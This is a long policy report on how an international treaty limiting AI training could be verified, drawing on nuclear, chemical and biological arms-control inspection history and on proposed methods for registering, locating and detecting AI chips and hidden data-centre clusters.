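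| Military uses of AI | Find ways to defeat the forces that use it | Defence and advantage |
| Locations of secret sites | Attack or sabotage them | Defence |
| Security flaws | Steal weights or tamper with a model | Safety |

Keeping model weights and security flaws secret protects even people with no stake in which country is ahead, because a thief could put a dangerous model beyond anyone's control. Secrecy about training methods mainly protects their owner's lead over rivals, although wider knowledge of efficient methods would also help others build dangerous models below a compute cap. The location of an ordinary commercial data centre is often public, but Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist revealing where all their chips are. They note that even in peacetime, this information could help someone plan a cyberattack.

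If two states reveal training methods of similar value, neither gets far ahead of the other, but if both reveal security flaws, each becomes easier to attack and gains more from attacking first. A treaty should therefore focus its protections on model weights, security flaws and secret military sites, and could allow inspections to reveal some commercial secrets. Companies would object, and governments might support them, since a commercial lead in AI can also be a military one.

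How much access a verifier needs also depends on the rule being checked. A verifier has to get close to the weights to run a safety test, but might be able to check a compute cap without seeing them. Harack and colleagues point out that a method would avoid the trade-off if it proved compliance and revealed either nothing else or only what a rival's spies already knew. They also advise states to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors have less to see.

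### Would anyone punish a cheat?

Wagman (2026), who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact can work without trust. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough that compliance is rational. The two countries would agree beforehand on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, both would slow or pause certain kinds of development.

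The inspection game supports this view, since trust appears nowhere in the formula. But L does, and L depends on what the injured state does after it detects a violation. Suppose it punishes a detected cheat only with probability r, and otherwise lets the cheat keep the gain. The condition becomes

p × r ≥ g/(g + L).

If r is 50 percent, the low-stakes treaty, whose threshold is 25 percent, now needs 50 percent detection. The high-stakes treaty, whose threshold is 90 percent, fails even if the verifier catches every violation.

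Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, raised this problem early in the Cold War and identified four consequences of detection: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty, and measures that go further. In Gan's model, the only punishment is restoration. Both countries return to racing, and the cheat loses the benefits of cooperation. Any head start the cheat keeps reduces even that penalty.

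There is some reason to doubt that states will respond firmly to violations. In a working paper for the arms control project Deep Cuts, Ifft writes that the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the US government usually avoids confronting violators to protect the arms control process. The institute is critical of arms control, but its argument is harder to dismiss because Ifft makes a similar judgement.

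Part of the test for an effectively verifiable treaty is whether timely remedies could reverse the damage from a violation (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). With AI they might not, because shutting down the chips that trained a forbidden model would not delete copies of its weights.

Fear of AI could also weaken the threat to restart. In Gan's model, a country that detects cheating restarts its own programme only if the influence it would recover is worth the extra cost and danger. That condition is met in the main example. But when Gan assumes that a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader prefers to keep waiting, even after it has caught the follower cheating. No amount of monitoring can then deter a violation, because the threat is not credible. It becomes credible after about six months of pause, once safety research has made a race less dangerous.

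The same fear can discourage cheating in the first place. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a model in which a high enough risk of catastrophe removes any reason to defect, even for a state that is sure to win. The paper calls this result unrealistic, because a cheating state with a large lead could give up some of it to take precautions. Relying on fear to keep both sides honest would be unwise. Governments could instead threaten penalties they would be willing to carry out, such as cutting off chip supplies. Each side has to believe the other's threats, though Wagman is right that a pact does not require either side to trust the other's intentions.

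### Rules that are hardly worth breaking

Negotiators can also reduce g, the gain from undetected cheating. If undetected cheating gains a state 0.1 and detection costs it 1, a 9 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it, and satellites and spies might provide that without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a state whose rival has a hundred. A total halt to AI development between equally matched states resembles the ban because, as Gan notes, any secret progress would immediately put the cheating state ahead.

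In a 1985 note to the director of the CIA, a staff member asked why the United States would want limits on the Soviet Union so sweeping that American security depended on on-site inspection. The same question applies to AI. Harack and colleagues explain that states accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They also think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project, because the joint institution would show members how it was using the resources.

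Agreements to share warnings about accidents or to protect weights from criminals also offer little reward for cheating, because each state benefits from its own compliance. The main objection to settling for them is that they would leave the race for capability largely unrestrained. Some could still make a stricter agreement last longer. In Gan's main example, a pause remains workable for about 19 months. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the pause remains workable for more than 25 months.

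## What arms control shows about inspection and hidden programmes

Governments have inspected each other's weapons programmes for more than half a century. Their record gives some evidence of how much inspectors need to see and what they tend to miss, both of which the formal models have to assume. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the nuclear part of that record and its relevance to AI. The cases below differ mainly in what the state had declared and where inspectors could go.

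| Case | What the state declared | Who had access | What inspectors found or missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles, inspections 1988–2001 | All missiles of the banned types, with their bases and factories | American and Soviet inspectors, at declared sites | They confirmed that both sides destroyed their declared missiles |
| Iraq's nuclear programme, to 1991 | Two research reactors, a fuel laboratory and a store | International inspectors, twice a year, in those buildings | They missed a large weapons programme, partly on the same site |
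| Soviet biological weapons, 1975–1992 | No weapons programme | No foreign inspectors until 1991 | An accident and a defector exposed the programme |
| Chemical weapons, from 1997 | Weapon stocks and certain chemical plants | International inspectors, at declared sites and, on request, anywhere | They confirmed the destruction of declared stocks; for at least 25 years no state asked for a search elsewhere |

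### Checking missiles without entering the factory

The first treaties limiting American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, signed in 1972, did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections for fear of espionage. Each side instead relied on national technical means, its own tools for watching the other from outside, such as satellites and radar. Some Americans were content with this arrangement. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* reports that Gerard Smith, who negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, testified that he would rather have satellites than inspectors if he had to choose, because inspections could produce ambiguous findings.

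The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side listed its missiles, bases and factories. Inspectors counted the missiles and watched soldiers destroy them. For the first three years, inspectors could also return at short notice 20 times a year.

The hardest problem was telling two Soviet missiles apart. The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which the Soviet Union was still assembling at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. An official American history, reproduced in FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, describes how up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gates around the clock. They could not enter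 the plant, but they could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and an imaging system showed them the dimensions of the missile inside. They could then distinguish the missiles by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

Eight times a year, the inspectors could also pick a canister and have it opened. This would have been a weak safeguard alone. If a plant ships 80 missiles a year and four of them are illegal, opening eight at random has about a 35 percent chance of exposing at least one. But every railcar was also imaged, so a cheat had to defeat two different checks.

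The imaging system caused the worst dispute. In March 1990 a railcar carrying an SS-25 left Votkinsk in what became known as the Votkinsk missile crisis, which Lifflander (2015) recalls as a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The missile was legal. According to FAS, Soviet officials objected to the imaging equipment, and the two sides settled the dispute within weeks by changing how the equipment worked, without reducing what the treaty entitled the Americans to see.

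A similar doubt arose at bases where SS-25s had replaced SS-20s, since an SS-25 canister might have hidden an SS-20. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the fast neutrons that the nuclear material gives off, which pass through the canister wall. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both types at Soviet bases to set benchmarks, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. At later inspections, the inspectors accepted a missile if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark. If the difference was larger, the Soviet side had to open the canister. After all the measurements, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings had been.

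The method was crude, which probably made it easier to accept. Both sides recorded the same data, and the neutron pattern could distinguish three warheads from one but was too coarse to reveal much about how they were built. Even so, the two sides took two years after signing the treaty to agree on how to take the measurements.

By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed all the missiles they had declared under the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. Inspections had ended in 2001 and had never covered undeclared sites, so the accusation depended on American intelligence. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate, though the timing of the accusation leaves this unclear.

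### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

A treaty that limited every warhead, including those in storage, would need a more intrusive measurement. Inspectors would want to know that a sealed container held a real warhead, since a state could otherwise "dismantle" dummies and keep its weapons. Detailed gamma-ray measurements would help them check, but could also reveal details that governments keep secret, including the composition and quantity of the material and something of what surrounds it.

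An information barrier is equipment that takes a sensitive reading and shows only whether it meets agreed criteria. The two sides agree on a few properties that a warhead must have. For a plutonium weapon, these might be that plutonium is present, that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and that the mass is above an agreed minimum. A detector takes the reading, a processor in the same sealed box compares it with the agreed values, and a green or red light comes on. The box then erases the reading. A British-Norwegian project built such a device with a germanium detector and two lights.

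The host may suspect that the box has a hidden memory that the inspectors will read later, while the inspectors may suspect that the host has rigged the green light. They can reduce both risks by designing the box together from simple parts and building several copies. The inspectors pick one copy at random for the measurement and others to take apart. Before and after the measurement, the two sides test the chosen copy on known samples, some of which should turn the light red. The host keeps that copy afterwards because it has been near the warhead.

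The questions also have to be fixed in advance, because a barrier can't protect a secret if inspectors can keep asking new ones. One yes-or-no answer about whether the mass is above a minimum reveals very little, but if inspectors could change the minimum each time, ten answers would place the true mass in one of 1,024 intervals.

A green light does not quite prove that the object is a weapon, since a determined cheat could put the right plutonium in a dummy. Comparing the object with a reference warhead is a stronger test, but the inspectors must then be sure that the reference is genuine. The INF inspectors handled this well by taking their reference measurements from missiles at operational bases.

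No treaty has yet used an information barrier to count warheads. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, used simpler methods. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their shape, as Baker recounts. They also used neutron detectors, first designed for the INF Treaty, to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were, according to Sandia Lab News. Checking for the absence of a warhead avoids much of the secrecy problem, since there is no warhead design to reveal. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes a trial of the same idea in which inspectors had to confirm that items at a storage site contained no nuclear weapons.

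### Iraq's undeclared programme

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check these declarations. Iraq had joined the treaty and signed the required inspection agreement. At the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, it had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a former member of the inspection team. Inspectors came twice a year and saw little beyond the declared facilities.

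Iraq ran a weapons programme for about a decade without the inspectors noticing, some of it at Tuwaitha in buildings other than those they inspected. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), then head of the agency's Iraq office, blames the assumption, shared by governments during the programme, that a state that had signed the treaty would keep to it. Under that assumption, inspectors only had to check what the state declared. Baker adds that the negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants and thought most states could not build them.

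After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything and gave inspectors very broad rights. Iraq at first denied having any material usable in weapons. In May the first team found buildings stripped of equipment, with rubble spread to cover traces. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed an electricity supply far larger than such a factory would need.

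Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha as soon as the team left. Experts who had worked on the American wartime bomb project studied pictures of the buildings at Tarmiya and helped identify the discs as magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium electromagnetically. The United States had abandoned this method long before. The next team followed the equipment to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The team then arrived at another camp without warning. While guards blocked the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment.

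On 7 July Iraq admitted to three uranium enrichment methods and to almost 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September inspectors acting on intelligence seized papers from two buildings in Baghdad, including a progress report on designing a nuclear bomb. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for days.

The inspectors used photographs to decide where to look, access to sites to confirm what was there, and documents to learn what it was for. Baute recalls that they had broadly uncovered Iraq's nuclear programme well before 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, which pushed Iraq to hand over many more records. Inspections could also clear a country of suspicion. In March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. American investigators who searched the country after the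 invasion found nothing to contradict that.

But few governments would agree to such access. Iraq accepted it under a cease-fire, and an inspector who served there, quoted by PNNL, an American national laboratory, thinks no treaty could give inspectors the same rights. SIPRI (2023) warns that the nuclear weapon inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya were not normal inspections in law and that their mandates differed widely.

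From 1997, governments accepted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that requires wider declarations and lets inspectors visit a broad range of other places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Baker finds no known major failure under it, though as of 2023 only one state, Iran, was known to have pursued a weapons programme while the protocol applied. Inspectors there followed up suspicions about three undeclared sites and found uranium particles in their samples. At declared plants, the agency aims for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material, but it still has no comparable process for finding secret plants and depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies.

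In North Korea, inspection worked but did not stop the weapons programme. Early inspections revealed that the state had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but years of diplomacy failed, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

### Biological weapons under a treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no inspectorate, and a state that suspects a violation can do little more than consult the suspected state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

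The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors. At about the time it signed, it began to expand its own weapons programme under Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Biopreparat came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. The United States publicly doubted it but had no right to inspect the site.

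The programme stayed secret until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. British and American experts visited four sites in 1991 and left suspicious, while their hosts denied everything. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed on mutual visits, but these stalled within a few years over access to military laboratories.

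Inspections might not have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme much sooner. A laboratory can destroy a culture and regrow it from a tiny sample, and making a vaccine takes much the same equipment as making a weapon. The 1991 visitors saw the buildings and still had no proof. But routine visits would have forced Soviet officials to keep a far more elaborate lie consistent for years, in front of people trained to notice gaps.

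In the 1990s, governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and biodefence secrets without catching determined cheats. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give three reasons why such a system has still not been achieved: many governments and companies are involved, the skills have spread worldwide, and civilian work is difficult to tell from military work. They expect a system for military AI to be even harder to achieve. They are probably right about small models and software, but a cluster of 100,000 chips for a large training run is much harder to hide than a fermenter.

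### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, falls between the openness forced on Iraq and having no inspectors at all. Members declare their weapon stocks and many of their chemical plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them routinely. Any member may also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The other state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

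The inspected state can limit what inspectors see under an arrangement called managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to checking for the chemicals listed in the convention and their breakdown products, which keeps the site's other chemistry secret, much as an information barrier hides a warhead's design. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of rooms instead of searching them all. If two rooms out of 20 hide forbidden work and inspectors pick five at random, they have about a 45 percent chance of entering at least one of the two. When a state withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

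This is the most useful precedent for a company or an army that would give inspectors only partial access to an AI data centre. It is largely untested, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. States were probably reluctant because an accusation can damage the accuser if inspectors find nothing. Even Syria did not face a challenge inspection. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

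The timetable would need rethinking for AI. A state can keep inspectors out of a site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, while they watch the exits. Traces of nerve agent tend to survive a hurried clean-up in that time. But an AI operator could wipe its chips' memory in minutes, so inspectors would need records made before they requested the inspection.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

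Baker's conclusion is hopeful, with conditions. The report considers rules on AI training that needs thousands of specialised chips. Compliance would be checked through mechanisms built into the chips, such as a log that shows if anyone has altered it. The report then compares the likely objections to such rules with those that nuclear negotiators overcame.

Almost all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Governments have also let inspectors stand close to missiles and centrifuges while keeping the designs secret. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than the nuclear inspections states already accept, although the estimate predates much of the recent building boom. The IAEA also overcame a lack of precedent. It started with research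 reactors, expanded to all declared plants in the 1960s and early 1970s, and gained its powers to look for undeclared ones only after Iraq's hidden programme was discovered.

Engineers would first have to develop private, secure and affordable ways of checking chips, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they can strengthen quickly once there is political will. Without those ways of checking chips, the comparison with nuclear arms control is much weaker, because nuclear inspectors never had to examine software or the inner workings of a rival's computers. Baker also acknowledges that AI has no obvious equivalent of the stray uranium particles that exposed activities in Iran.

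Baker shows that states have overcome each obstacle in at least one case, but not that they could overcome all of them in a single treaty. Governments revealed their missile bases when satellites could already find them, and most of the states that accepted inspectors near their centrifuges were not in an arms race.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at PNNL, see a more fundamental difference between nuclear and AI verification. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. Their main example is the neutron detector used under the INF Treaty. They argue that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour before it happens. Research that tries to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings has not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

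This objection is strong against verifying that a model is safe, but weaker against verifying a limit on compute, which is Baker's subject. Fujimoto and Benz themselves call compute quantifiable and verifiable, and suggest research into compute limits for military AI. Counting operations is still less secure than counting warheads, because an operator can rewrite its software to make one job resemble another, while a state cannot change how plutonium decays.

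The seals that IAEA nuclear inspectors put on containers and cameras can be broken, but not without leaving a sign. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that monitoring devices on AI chips should aim for the same standard, because making them tamper-proof is unrealistic when the adversary is a state.

### A small and favourable sample

All these lessons come from a small number of cases. Baker counts a little over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, and only two other major arms control treaties with them since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. If Coe and Vaynman are right that states avoid deals where inspection would expose too much, the treaties that were signed come mostly from the easier cases, and their success is weak evidence about a technology as secret as advanced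 AI.

The good record of the best nuclear verification systems is also based on very few attempts to cheat. A system that catches half of serious violations would still have a one-in-four chance of catching both of the first two. Undiscovered violations don't appear in the record.

Most of the tools took years to develop, and many started out more modest. A network of about 300 stations that listens for nuclear explosions has been under construction for more than two decades. It detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, even though the test ban it was built to serve has never entered into force. Governments can therefore build a verification system before the treaty it serves takes effect. AI monitors would lack one of the network's advantages, because training runs don't send shock waves across borders the way explosions do.

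Two-party treaties can also leave gaps in other countries. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* records that West Germany and several Warsaw Pact states destroyed their own shorter-range missiles by separate national decisions, outside the treaty's inspections. American and Soviet inspectors also needed the consent of the countries where the superpowers had stationed missiles. An AI treaty would similarly need the cooperation of countries that host chips.

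### After New START

New START had the most developed of these inspection systems between rivals, but its inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty, the last one limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026.

President Putin had offered to keep to New START's central limits while the two sides worked out a replacement. President Trump turned this down, and the US secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Six months after the treaty expired, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cited a source who said the two countries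 were not discussing the subject and Moscow saw no point in further proposals.

Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control treaties, points out that the same countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. As of December, neither Russia nor China was negotiating limits with the United States. Over three decades, inspectors had learned how to count a rival's warheads without seeing their design, but no treaty now provides for them to do so.

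## Designs for finding and counting AI chips

Nobody keeps an official list of the world's AI chips, so a treaty that limited AI training would have to begin by making one. For any country, the sum is

hidden chips = chips made + imports − exports − scrapped chips − declared chips.

Small errors in these figures matter because a dangerous hidden stock could be a tiny share of the total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million. A cluster of 10,000 chips is 0.05 percent of that, so a verifier relying on chip counts alone would have to account for 99.95 percent of the world's chips to rule out a hidden cluster of that size. In a country with 2 million chips, the verifier would have to account for 99.5 percent.

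Public counts are much rougher than this. They are usually given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work as the various chips being counted. In April 2026 Epoch AI, the research group whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, corrected a mistake that had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. A verifier would have to add inspections, remote checks and intelligence to the bookkeeping.

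### Ten methods and the consent they need

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early overview, sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they require. Five need no cooperation from the suspected state, three need its permission, and two need rules on how companies design chips.

| Method | What it could reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
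| Satellite and aerial images | Cooling equipment, heat, construction | The state builds underground or pumps heat into a lake |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and projects | The project is small and its staff are closely watched |
| Energy monitoring | Large, steady demand for power | The state puts the chips inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Unexplained imports of chips | The state uses older or home-made chips |
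| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Shell companies do the buying |
| Data-centre inspections | The number of chips at a declared site | The chips are at an undeclared site |
| Chip-factory inspections | The number of chips produced | A factory hides part of its output |
| Inspections of AI developers | Training projects, through interviews, documents and code | Staff and records leave things out |
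| Location tracking on chips | Where each chip is | Another device answers in the chip's place |
| Automatic reporting by chips | Forbidden uses | The owner tampers with the chip |

The division is less clear in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aircraft need a country's permission to fly over it. A state with something to hide can refuse. Getting electricity records usually requires a utility's cooperation or espionage.

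Koopmanschap and Barten sort the methods by task instead. A verifier has to stop monitored chips from breaking the rule, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody declared. In the eight proposals for international agreements they compared, more measures address the first task than either of the others. But they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as forbidden projects get smaller. A verifier might have to complete that search only once, at the start of the treaty, if no new chips could escape monitoring afterwards.

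Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Governments could already inspect sites and use power data to spot large clusters. Chip registries and simple location checks need some engineering, while a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations still needs basic development. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

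### Counting chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier with access to factory records could assign every chip an ID and track it through testing, packaging, delivery and eventual destruction. The memory makers' sales records could provide a second count.

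This depends on access to factories in several countries, including China. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an American think tank's average of several estimates, which is that Huawei could make the equivalent of 390,000 Nvidia H200s in 2026. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100. If that estimate were 10 percent too low, the verifier would miss the equivalent of 39,000 H200s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 74 days at the speed assumed below. The verifier could correct such an error only with Chinese factory records or good intelligence about them, not with American and Taiwanese records.

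Starting to track chips early would help. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. If that growth continued, after 18 months the chips sold before tracking began would make up only a quarter of all the computing power ever sold, and after 27 months an eighth. But the old chips that hadn't broken down would still be there, and 10,000 of them could still exceed a fixed cap.

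### Checking the registry

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech system that governments could start using soon. Each country reports where its AI chips are, a registry records their owners and locations, and inspectors visit to check a random sample of serial numbers.

Sampling reduces the number of chips inspectors need to check. If 1 percent of the registered chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample size needed depends on the share missing, so 300 would be enough even if a state had a million chips and had secretly moved 10,000. If it had moved only 1,000, inspectors would need to check about 3,000.

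Inspectors must be able to reach every chip in the sample, so laws that exempt military sites would leave a gap. An operator might also move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest security cameras and perimeter controls, and think it may help to gather chips into fewer buildings. Chips fail and owners discard them, so a missing chip doesn't prove cheating, and the registry would have to record each disposal. The main weakness is that a sample drawn from the registry can't include unregistered chips.

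### Remote location checks

A remote check could show that a chip is still in roughly its registered location. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A landmark in Singapore could confirm that a chip was not in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network also causes delay.

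*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a software version as feasible and relatively cheap. According to Ansari, the paper estimates that setting up and maintaining several dozen landmarks would cost under a million dollars over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It favours the same kind of check, combined with physical inspections to follow up leads, but calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

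Scher and Thiergart's biggest technical worry is that someone could extract a chip's key and load it into a cheap device in Singapore, which would reply on time while the real chip ran somewhere else. They doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from the most capable governments, and they expect better-protected chips to take at least two years to develop.

A state that wants to train a model secretly could also disconnect its chips. The chips would then stop replying, and the verifier would have a list of serial numbers to ask about. The check is most useful for deciding where to send inspectors, and it only works for chips that are in the registry and have the necessary software.

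CSET designed its proposal for American export controls and would have a third party, certified by the US Commerce Department, run the servers. China would be unlikely to accept that arrangement in a treaty. The objection would be stronger if the system could also shut chips down remotely, which Ansari notes would give the few countries that produce chips power over everyone else's computing.

### What a hidden cluster would give away

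As in the earlier example of the cap, suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training. Suppose it also draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server's power, about the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach 10^26 operations and what someone might see from outside.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Power | Signs outside the building |
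|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant and power supply |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 79 years | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container |

Each cluster would use the same energy over the whole run, about 69 million kilowatt-hours, because a smaller one has to run for longer. A violator willing to wait could therefore use a smaller cluster, which is much harder to notice. Scher and Thiergart assume slightly more power per chip, so their 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes.

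Satellite images reveal the larger sites mainly through their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examined satellite images of known data centres and found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. They acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

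Power data gives a weaker signal. A utility can notice a steady 10-megawatt load, but between 335 and 1,325 data centres were above that size by a 2023 estimate, and factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. At 0.1 megawatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres and millions of ordinary businesses. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based search for AI training would raise a false alarm.

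All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier could not entirely rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tried to hide them, though concealing 100,000 would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart think a search might work for secret data centres with more than 50,000 chips, but they would not want a treaty to depend on it. They note that a naval reactor can supply tens of megawatts of electricity or more without a connection to the public grid.

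On these figures, a verifier has a good chance of finding the 100,000-chip site, but needs to find it before it is finished because the training run takes only a month. Construction takes much longer, and satellites can watch it. The 10,000-chip site is small enough for a determined government to hide, but it would have to stay hidden through more than nine months of training, with engineers, guards and suppliers who all know something about it. The smaller sites would be nearly impossible to see from outside, but they don't threaten this cap on their own.

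A state could also divide the large cluster. Scher and Thiergart consider a run spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, and suppose the split makes the run 30 percent more expensive. If the run also took 30 percent longer, it would finish in 38 days. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, below the level at which the satellite test succeeded.

Splitting also makes secrecy harder, because every site is another chance to be caught. If each of the 20 sites had a 5 percent chance of discovery, independent of the others, the verifier would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. At 1 percent per site, the chance falls to 18 percent. Insiders may matter more than satellites here, since more sites need more people. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers and regularly interviewing staff in person, in case the state blocks other ways of contacting the verifier.

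### Chips already unaccounted for

American export controls show how well outsiders can track chips today. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. From indictments and press investigations, Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimated the total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's computing power. A single operator with all 660,000 could complete the forbidden run in less than five days, but the chips are probably scattered among many buyers.

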